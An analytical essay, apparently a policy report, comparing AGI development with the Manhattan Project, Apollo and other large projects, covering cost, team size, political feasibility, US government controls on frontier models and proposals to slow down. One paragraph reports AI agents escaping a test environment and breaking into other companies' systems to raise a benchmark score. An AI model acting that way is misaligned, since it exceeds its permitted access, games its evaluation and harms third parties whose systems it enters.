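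Martin and Halina list five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project: nuclear physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project began, building a bomb was a tightly defined problem, the flight of refugees from Europe had brought many of the world's experts together in one country, the project's funding was unprecedented, and fear of a German bomb motivated everyone.

Funding no longer distinguishes AGI development from the Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project came anywhere near Manhattan-like numbers and that such funding required "the single-minded devotion of a wealthy state", probably in wartime. Companies have since spent more than the Manhattan Project did, in peacetime. The difference in urgency has also shrunk. American officials now talk of racing China, and companies race each other, though few of their staff can feel the urgency that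 physicists felt in 1942, when they believed Hitler might get the bomb first.

The difference in scientific understanding is harder to judge. Researchers still have no theory of intelligence comparable to the nuclear physics of 1942. But their methods have improved fairly predictably with more computing power and data, which has let companies spend enormous sums productively without such a theory. Spending ahead of the science is still risky. From 1983 to 1993, the American military's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on a Strategic Computing Initiative that Levin and Maas describe as an early attempt at AGI. In their account, it failed because the agency misjudged how much basic work remained. People who invoke the Manhattan Project or Apollo seldom mention it. Martin and Halina warn that such analogies give a new project the authority of the famous one and also imply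 that it will succeed.

Their remaining points still hold up well. Developers still do not agree on what would count as AGI, and the experts work for competing employers instead of one government laboratory. Who employs the experts is a separate question from how many a project needs and how far they can divide the work.

Martin and Halina do accept one similarity. They expect that the people who build AI, like those who built the bomb, may have little say in its use once they succeed. In June 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon and predicted an arms race. The government used it anyway, and the arms race followed. AI companies have more control than the physicists had because they own their models, but a state that thought AGI decisive for its security could take much of that control away.

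They propose the electrical grid as a better comparison. The grid grew piecemeal. Private firms built it first, people quarrelled over its form and ownership, and regulation came later. This describes the AI industry of 2026 much better than a secret laboratory in the desert does. But the comparison is about how the two developed, so it can't settle whether a system able to do nearly all cognitive work would have effects as gradual as those of electric light.

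### Apollo as the model

Matt Chessen, a technology policy fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell, former chief AI officer of the US Department of Defense, want a large American programme but think the commission chose the wrong precedent. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue for an Apollo programme instead.

They object most to secrecy. People adopt technologies they trust, and a secret, centralized military project would give them good reason to be suspicious. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They think the public still came to fear it because of its association with weapons and the invisible effects of radiation. Accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl surely contributed too, so the example does not show how much harm secrecy did.

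Chessen and Martell also deny that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage just by existing. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think the country that applies AI most widely will gain the most. They add that a contest to build the biggest data centres and power stations would play to China's strengths. Their programme would spread AI through schools and small businesses, fund methods that companies neglect, pay for safety research, collect data on how experts solve problems, expand the electricity supply and pursue diplomacy with China to avoid a military race.

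These may be good policies, but they bear little resemblance to Apollo, which had one goal, one deadline and one customer. According to a 2010 paper in the journal *Research Policy*, quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, the government was the only customer for both projects, and neither needed large numbers of people and companies to adopt new technology. Chessen and Martell want that widespread adoption, and one of their examples, the agricultural extension offices that taught American farmers new methods, is a better model for it than Apollo.

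Apollo is more useful as evidence that a great power can compete in the open. The Soviet Union could watch American launches on television, and this openness helped the United States, which wanted the prestige of being seen to win. Openness would be riskier for AGI if published details helped others build a dangerous system, whereas film of the Moon landing could not teach anyone how to get there. Chessen and Martell acknowledge part of this problem when they call for protecting advanced models from theft.

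### Whether cost predicts historical effect

The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of GDP at their peaks, but Apollo changed much less, even though it was perhaps the more admired achievement. The Manhattan Project produced nuclear weapons, which permanently changed how great powers weigh going to war.

Chessen and Martell credit Apollo with technical spin-offs, a generation of scientists and engineers, and the beginnings of the commercial launch industry. Apollo was also among the largest early buyers of integrated circuits, but the Minuteman missile programme was buying them at the same time, so the chip industry would probably have grown without a Moon landing. The ability to land people on the Moon did not last. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, observes that Apollo remains the only programme to have done so, more than half a century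 later. Apollo was therefore fast and highly contingent, since no other country has done it since, but its effect on most people's lives was neither large nor lasting.

The Human Genome Project cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Apollo, after allowing for inflation. Sequencing one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. Doctors now use sequencing to diagnose rare diseases and choose cancer treatments, and laboratories use it to track new viruses. The benefits for ordinary medicine came more slowly than politicians promised when they celebrated the first draft in 2000. Even so, the project's effects have grown with time while Apollo's have faded, and the knowledge it produced is practically impossible to lose. The project is a weaker example of a historical cause because the world would probably have had the genome at about the same time without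 it, though perhaps with a company controlling access. Celera published its own draft sequence in the same month as the public project.

Neither project was a turning point on the scale of industrialization. A handful of cases can't establish a statistical relationship, but they are enough to show that a project's price is a poor guide to its effects. The price reflects how difficult the goal is and how badly the sponsor wants it. A government that spends 0.4% of GDP on a project must expect something important in return, but the US government mainly wanted Apollo to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, which it had done by 1969.

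Spending on infrastructure is more informative, because it partly measures use. Railway companies laid more track where freight and passengers paid for it, so the railways' share of GDP was a sign of how much they were changing the country. Companies can still build too far ahead of demand, as telecoms firms did in the late 1990s when they laid fibre that went unused for years. Brown reports that Van Nieuwerburgh also expects an oversupply of data centres "sooner or later".

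So far, spending on AI has far outpaced its economic effects. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy and found that the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. Those gains come from people building and buying things, so they would appear even if the data centres sat unused. He thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs small and debatable. Customers' payments will be better evidence of AI's value than the cost of the data centres, since a firm that renews its contract year after year presumably finds the system useful.

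## How many people it takes

Half a million people worked on the first atomic bombs, but President Truman and a few advisers decided to drop them. The number of people who build AGI may likewise differ greatly from the number who decide how it affects history. A small team can also release a technology whose effects depend on millions of other people.

### Surface area and the runway

Adding people speeds up a project only if they can share the work. Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how easily people can divide a problem and work on its parts at the same time. In 1932 the American government could have spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew enough to break the problem into parts. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build one. One group could enrich uranium while others worked on metallurgy or explosives,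 so more money could speed up the project.

A field reaches what Levin and Maas call the "runway" when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and an enormous engineering project could finish the job within a few years. They consider three cases for AGI:

- **The runway is still ahead.** Researchers must first discover or understand something basic about intelligence, and extra staff and money would help only afterwards.
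- **The field is already on the runway.** Existing methods would produce AGI if somebody applied enough computing power, data and engineering to them.
- **There is no runway.** One last insight, perhaps from mathematics or neuroscience, suddenly makes AGI possible with existing technology. A few people could supply it, and a giant project would have been little help.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the first case most likely. They considered the third surprising, because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed large-scale engineering. But they chose those projects because they were large. Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in one paper in 2017. Other people then needed years of engineering and vast computing power to get the most out of it. A last insight about AGI would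 also depend on computers and software that many others had built, so a few people might finish AGI but could hardly build it from scratch.

The AI industry of 2026 shows some of the signs that Levin and Maas associate with a runway. Equipment makes up much of the cost, researchers can test many changes to software quickly, and companies have found uses for far larger budgets. Other signs are missing. Nobody has a list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI, or a reliable estimate of how much computing power it would take. Companies can therefore spend more to build better models without knowing whether the same methods will lead to AGI.

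### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360 in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he explained why adding people can slow down a project even when they can divide the work among themselves. His best-known conclusion, Brooks's law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

New workers need training, which takes up the time of experienced ones, and everybody then has more colleagues to coordinate with. If each of *n* people has to coordinate with every other, the number of pairs is

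n(n − 1)/2

Ten people form 45 pairs that have to coordinate, a hundred form 4,950, and a thousand form 499,500. The amount of work each person can do stays the same, so at some point adding another worker takes up more of the project's time than that worker contributes.

Brooks describes three programmers who have four months to do a job that should take 12 person-months. After two months they have finished only the first quarter, so nine person-months of work remain. Their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. At the end of that month, seven person-months remain for five people. On these figures alone, they would finish about 4.4 months after the project began, compared with five if nobody had joined. Brooks expects the team to lose that gain because it must divide the work again and test the result for longer. This extra work would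 have to take about three person-months to cancel the gain, which is plausible but not inevitable. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification.

The formula also describes the worst case, in which everyone has to coordinate with everyone else. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders deal with other teams, they have 495 pairs to coordinate instead of 4,950. This arrangement works when the parts of a project depend little on one another. NASA relied on it for Apollo. According to *The Program Management Concept*, part of a history of the agency, more than 250 subcontractors supplied parts for the Saturn rockets, and managers struggled to get all the groups to work together.

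Brooks thought small teams were too slow for very large systems. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years, and more than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak. In a later chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he imagines giving the job to ten people who are each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and whose productivity rises another sevenfold because they communicate more easily. They would still need about ten years, by which time the product might be obsolete. He favoured Harlan Mills's proposal to organize programmers like a surgical team, with one person designing and writing the program and everyone else supporting that person.

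### Do small teams have the better ideas?

Large teams might be good at engineering and still be less likely to have the original idea that AGI needs. The best-known evidence for this comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), which covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They call a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it drew on, which suggests that it replaced that work. Their index is

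D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B is the number that cite both it and its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. If F is 10, B is 4 and R is 6, D is 0.3. The index runs from −1, for work that only develops earlier ideas, to 1, for work that completely eclipses them.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, their average ranking for disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Physics World reported that single authors were 72% more likely than teams of five to write a paper in the most disruptive 5%. Part of the difference arises because large and small teams study different subjects. But *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier version of the work, found that nearly two thirds of the effect remained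 after the researchers compared each scientist's own work across team sizes and allowed for the topic. The pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computing, fields that include AI and whose researchers often publish at conferences that the data left out.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues disputed the result, finding that larger teams were slightly more disruptive once they allowed for the number of references and citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this analysis counted only five years of citations. When they counted ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive. They argue that small teams' work takes longer to be recognized.

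Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that large teams cite more references. The more references a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite one of them, which lowers the paper's disruption score however original it is. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. They then designed a measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time. Across 47 million papers, the average score on this measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

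The new measure is also much better than the old one at identifying papers that won a Nobel Prize or similar recognition. But it may partly measure fame, because highly cited papers tend to score well on it, and both prizewinning papers and those by large teams are highly cited. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive, and they studied only papers, not patents or software. Their work still removes most of the reason to think that the decisive idea for AGI would have to come from a small team. How a team is organized may also matter, since *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* finds that hierarchical teams produce less novel work.

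### Counting the workforce

The historian Alex Wellerstein found the Manhattan Project's employment figures in a once-secret report on its personnel. His *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) explains that the usual figure, peak employment, is misleading because workers came and went. About a fifth of the construction workers at the plutonium site in Hanford, Washington, left each month. He therefore also estimated the total number of people who had worked on the project by the end of the war.

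*Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, from a NASA history, puts the Apollo workforce at 36,000 civil servants in 1966 and 376,700 contractor employees in 1965. AP reports a similar total of 400,000 people for the first Moon landing, including divers, seamstresses and secretaries.

| Project | People | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, June 1944 | 125,310 | Everyone employed at the peak |
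| Manhattan Project, to August 1945 | About 485,000 | Everyone who had worked on it |
| Los Alamos and related sites | A couple of thousand at most | Staff where scientists designed the bombs |
| Soviet atomic bomb | About 600,000 | Everyone who had worked on it |
| Apollo, 1965–66 | About 413,000 | NASA staff and contractors' employees |
| GPT, 2018 | 4 | Authors of the paper |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 6 | Authors of the paper |
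| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | Authors of the paper |
| GPT-4, 2023 | More than 200 | People credited in the report |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | More than 3,000 | Authors of the report |

The number of names on these AI papers grew several hundredfold in seven years. Some of that growth came from giving credit more generously, since the later lists include people who worked on safety tests, computing equipment and products. But the companies have grown too, and by 2026 the leading ones employed thousands of people.

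These counts leave out most of the labour. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the chips, employs more than 40,000. Both also serve customers outside the AI industry.

Furman puts domestic work on the extra investment at about 0.3% of GDP. If this work employs as many people per dollar as the rest of the economy, roughly 0.3% of American workers, or nearly half a million people, build and equip data centres. The Manhattan Project employed about 0.2% of the labour force at its peak. In both cases the designers are a small minority. Los Alamos had less than 2% of the Manhattan Project's workers, and most of the others built and ran factories.

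### AI agents as team members

AI agents could make the group of designers and researchers smaller again. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The result implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings of it than an ordinary computer needs.

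Aaronson and Ambainis had reduced this question to one about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads the data T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the individual bits, of degree at most 2T. They conjectured that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit noticeably influences its value. If so, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then find the next one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly mattered.

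PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, and the system later improved the result twice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis in the late 2000s, names two people who led the effort, David Turturean and Jim Halverson. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that some specialists had built whole research programmes around the conjecture, and that people would very likely have proved it given some more years.

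The proof took much more than two leaders and three days. Thousands of people at Anthropic and its suppliers had made the model possible. PSI had built the software around the model, though Aaronson does not know how much that software contributed. The proof uses ideas from several mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August then studied the full proof and wrote an explanation for other experts. The agents did the searching that people would otherwise have done, but they relied on many people's earlier work.

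Agents need less of the training that Brooks described, because every copy of a model starts with the same general knowledge, but they still have to coordinate. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier-Stokes problem could form about 50 million pairs, so a group that size has to divide up the work, as a group of people would. Copies of one model may also miss the same things, in which case the ten-thousandth copy adds less than a person with different training would.

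By late 2026, agents could already do much of the work that Mills's surgical team gives to support staff, and in mathematics they could sometimes do the surgeon's work. Open-ended AI research still needed people to choose the problem and judge the results. If agents could do that too, a few people with enough computing power might do work that now takes thousands.

### Whether any one team matters

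The first company to build AGI might change history less than it seems to, because others might have built it soon afterwards. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the knowledge a discovery depends on, someone is likely to make it.

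A list of shared discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it omits discoveries that only one person made. On the other hand, people usually stop working on a problem when somebody else announces a solution, which prevents many discoveries from being made twice.

AI companies have recently provided examples of near-simultaneous discovery. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November 2026. Researchers were also close to OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result when the company announced it. The leading companies use similar methods and chips and hire from the same small group of experts, so they will probably reach many results at about the same time.

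Suppose five companies each have a 70% chance of building AGI within twenty years, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%, and closing one company lowers it only to 99.2%. But if the five are evenly matched, the closed company had about a one in five chance of being first. Real companies' chances are not independent, so the exact percentages mean little, but the example shows how one company can matter much more to who builds AGI first than to whether anyone builds it.

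The atomic bomb is a partial exception. Scientists in France, Britain and Germany were also working on nuclear fission around the start of the Second World War. According to a Department of Energy history of the Manhattan Project, Germany occupied France in 1940, and Britain could not afford a full bomb programme while fighting for survival. Only the American project had the resources to succeed during the war. Several companies can now afford to pursue AGI, so losing any one of them would probably delay it by months or a few years at most. That could change if costs rose so much that only one company or government could afford it.

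### Who decides what AGI does

A small team could still greatly influence how AGI affects people. Its members would choose what behaviour to train into the system, whose instructions it follows, who can use it and when to release it. Every copy of a model has the same training, so a decision by a dozen people can reach hundreds of millions of users at once. No engineer ever had that much control over how factories used electric motors. If AGI gave its owner lasting power over everyone else, the few people who made these choices would matter more than almost anyone in history.

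Close rivals limit that influence. A developer with a three-month lead can spend three months on extra safety tests and still be first, but if it spends six, a less careful company may overtake it. Customers can also leave a company whose system refuses too many requests. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects depend on how firms and governments choose to use it, millions of people will help decide those effects over several decades. A small team would have the most influence if AGI came suddenly and the team had a long lead over its rivals.

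Employees have some influence as well, because a company that needs many skilled people needs their consent. Few of the Manhattan Project's workers could use this influence, since most did not know what they were making. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says Americans were astounded to learn, after Hiroshima, of a secret operation with a workforce comparable to the car industry's. AI researchers, by contrast, know what they are building and are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week.

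The staff used their power to restore a chief executive, but they could also have used it to change how the company developed AI. AI agents would weaken that power, because a company whose AI systems did most of its research could lose most of its employees and carry on. Its owners, its suppliers of chips and electricity, and governments would then be the main groups able to stop it.

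## Whether politics would permit it

Governments can stop a technical project by refusing to pay for it, by banning it or by restricting what people do with the result. A project is politically feasible if governments and the public will fund it, permit it and put up with it. For AGI, that involves three questions:

- Will somebody pay for AGI, and will governments allow them to build it?
- Could governments or companies stop it if they wanted to?
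- Will societies let people use it widely enough for it to change much?

The answers may differ. A country could let a company build AGI and then forbid hospitals and courts to rely on it.

### Projects that needed votes

Americans were never united behind Apollo's cost, though people often cite the program as proof of what a united country can do. The historian Roger Launius collected polls from the 1960s and found that between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority thought Apollo was worth the money only around the first landing, in July 1969. Apollo survived because Congress wanted to beat the Soviet Union and because the program's contracts brought jobs to many states. After the United States won the race, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings.

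The Superconducting Super Collider had no such rival. It was a planned particle accelerator in an 87-kilometre tunnel under Texas, much larger than the Large Hadron Collider. Twenty-five states competed to host it, and most of their politicians lost interest when Texas won. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $10 billion, and the end of the Cold War removed one reason to pay for American prestige. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel dug. A few months earlier, the space station had survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. Physicists in Geneva found the Higgs boson in 2012, so the cancellation delayed the discovery and moved it to Europe.

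A project that needs money from a legislature every year must win approval each time. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each annual budget, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. The Manhattan Project avoided this danger through secrecy, since few members of Congress knew what they were paying for.

Private investors have paid for the work on AGI, so no legislature had to approve it, and opponents have to pass a law to stop it instead of blocking a budget. In the United States, a bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. If it had an even chance with each, it would have a one in eight chance of becoming law. A divided Congress that might have cancelled a public AGI programme is therefore likely to leave a private one alone. Investors can still withdraw their money, possibly faster than any legislature would.

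### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. The collider doesn't qualify, because Congress mainly objected to its price. Supersonic airliners, nuclear power and human cloning come closer, though each had other problems.

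In 1971 Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing, after a campaign against its cost, its noise and its possible damage to the ozone layer. Two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France had already built Concorde, but airlines flew only 14 of them, mostly across the Atlantic. Restrictions on use helped destroy the market for an aircraft that two governments had paid for, though Concorde's heavy fuel use also contributed. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban.

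Nuclear power needed licences and local consent, as well as customers. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered, partly because of public opposition and stricter safety rules, and partly because building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. A country that rejected nuclear power changed its own energy supply, but other countries could keep using the technology. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

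Human cloning is the most complete case of restraint in developing a technology. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned cloning people. There is still no credible report of a cloned person, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But countries gave up almost nothing by banning it, because few people wanted to clone themselves and the procedure would have been dangerous for the child.

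AGI would be much harder to give up. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called AI a "glittering prize" worth trillions of dollars a year, which he thought would make any restraint very difficult (Axios, *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026). He runs a company competing for that prize, but the history of cloning supports his view, since people have found restraint easiest where they had little to gain from going ahead.

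### Forecasts of a government takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the American government to take charge of AGI. In *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The companies might stay privately owned and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

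His reasons were that no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competing companies would find it hard to slow down when they needed time for safety work. He also thought governments could change course abruptly. American officials played down COVID-19 in early 2020, but within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

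The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepted most of these premises but not the conclusion in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024). Electricity, steel and computing are essential to modern armies, yet governments mostly buy them from private firms. A government can protect a bomber by guarding its blueprints and the last few steps of production, without taking over every power station that supplies the factory. Tabarrok regards nuclear weapons as the exception. He thinks a government takeover would make sense if AGI were a single oracle and army that could do anything on command, but not if it were "intelligence on tap" that thousands of organizations combined with their own tools and secrets.

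One weakness in the comparison with electricity is that the most advanced AI depends on a few chip makers and very large data centres, which a government could seize or guard. Nobody could have kept generators from a rival by controlling a few factories. A stolen copy of a model would also be immediately useful to its new owner.

By December 2026, Tabarrok's forecast looked more accurate on ownership and Aschenbrenner's on control. Companies still owned the leading models and paid for them. The closest thing to a national project was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It told the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science, not AGI. But officials were doing much more than buying AI. During a contract dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, warned that he could invoke the Defense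 Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Aschenbrenner's deadline was also still a year or two away.

### Control without a licensing law

The change in Washington began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. Amodei later wrote that it proved AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". The White House prepared an executive order, but Trump called off the signing in May because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*), and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

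On 2 June he signed a new version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

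Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off every foreign national from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a way around the model's safeguards, but that it had seen the technique find only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier model releases.

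Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then OpenAI had agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at first. OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials cleared a broad release in July. In August they reportedly completed the voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

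The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, warns that a president could use secret rules to favour political allies or a company in which his family had invested. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but the danger follows from the lack of public standards. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* also describes the order as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion.

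The episode bears on whether anyone could stop AGI. Officials needed only one letter to make Anthropic withdraw a product that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could do this because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. They could not have recalled a model if people had already downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The directive also restricted access only to finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train better ones.

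Congress could write such powers into law. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and the Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any restriction. Early proposals included the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. In December 2026 the publication Transformer described three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. None had become law.

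States had acted sooner but required less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws could expose a careless company, but they don't limit how capable its models may become.

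### Public opinion and local opposition

Americans are more worried about AI than their government's early policy suggested. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. That summer, the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

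Those answers don't mean that 80% would vote for a pause. People can support a safety rule without knowing what they would have to give up for it, and they may care more about prices, health care or immigration when they vote. Apollo went ahead despite lukewarm public support, and AI companies don't need majority approval either.

AI companies need land, electricity and planning permission for their data centres, which gives local politicians a vote that Congress never had. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. About $46 billion of that was delayed rather than blocked. Residents often object to noise, water use and electricity bills, not to AGI. If one county refuses, a company can try another, so scattered protests are more likely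 to raise the cost of AGI than to prevent it. Local opposition could become a serious constraint if states adopted the same limits at once or refused to connect large new sites to the grid.

People can also object to how others use AI. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have a contract that rules out fully automated terminals. A medical licensing rule or a union contract can protect a job even when AGI could do it well. Better products and training would not remove such limits, so they are separate from the slow reorganization of firms that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

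These restrictions would mainly limit AGI's effects on ordinary work and would do little about its use in weapons, secret research or an AI company's own laboratories. A society could therefore keep human doctors, teachers and judges and still face a struggle over military power.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman paused model training and later said developers might have to pace their work while society prepared for the new capabilities.

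A week after the announcement, AI company employees published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted governments to be able to arrange a pause, but did not ask for an immediate one.

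In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. He wanted governments to make those standards a condition of further development, with auditors or international bodies enforcing them. He thought the strongest reason to keep building smarter models quickly was to defend against other people's AI, but he did not think this excused recklessness. His company was still working towards an automated AI researcher, so the essay is better evidence that he was alarmed than that his company would show restraint.

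The difficulty is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing although both would be better off if both slowed down. Suppose two companies each value racing alone at 4, a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 1 and slowing down alone at 0. By racing, a company gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down together.

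The dilemma changes if companies believe that racing is dangerous. A company that expects to lose control of its own AGI might value racing alone at only 2. It would then prefer to slow down if it could be sure its rival would too, and the main obstacle would be checking that the rival kept its promise. Pachocki's warnings suggest that some developers think this way, but investors and governments may not.

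Companies also face legal trouble if they arrange a slowdown among themselves, because an agreement to limit production may violate competition law. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. A government rule that applied to every developer would avoid much of this problem and reassure each company that its American rivals had to slow down too.

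### China's position

An American rule would not bind Chinese developers. Chinese leaders have called for international governance of AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. China also regulates its own industry closely, and since 2023 it has required companies to submit many public chatbots for security assessment, partly to keep the chatbots' answers politically acceptable.

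But China's government wants AI to spread quickly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Neither that plan nor the proposed organization commits China to a limit on its models' capabilities. A state can want rules about safety and content and still want its companies to catch up.

American opponents of restraint argue that China would carry on. That is a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that both sides could check. China has its own reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Governments have overestimated their rivals before. Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme by 1942, three years before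 the Manhattan Project succeeded, and the Soviet lead in missiles that Americans feared in the late 1950s did not exist.

### Models that their makers keep to themselves

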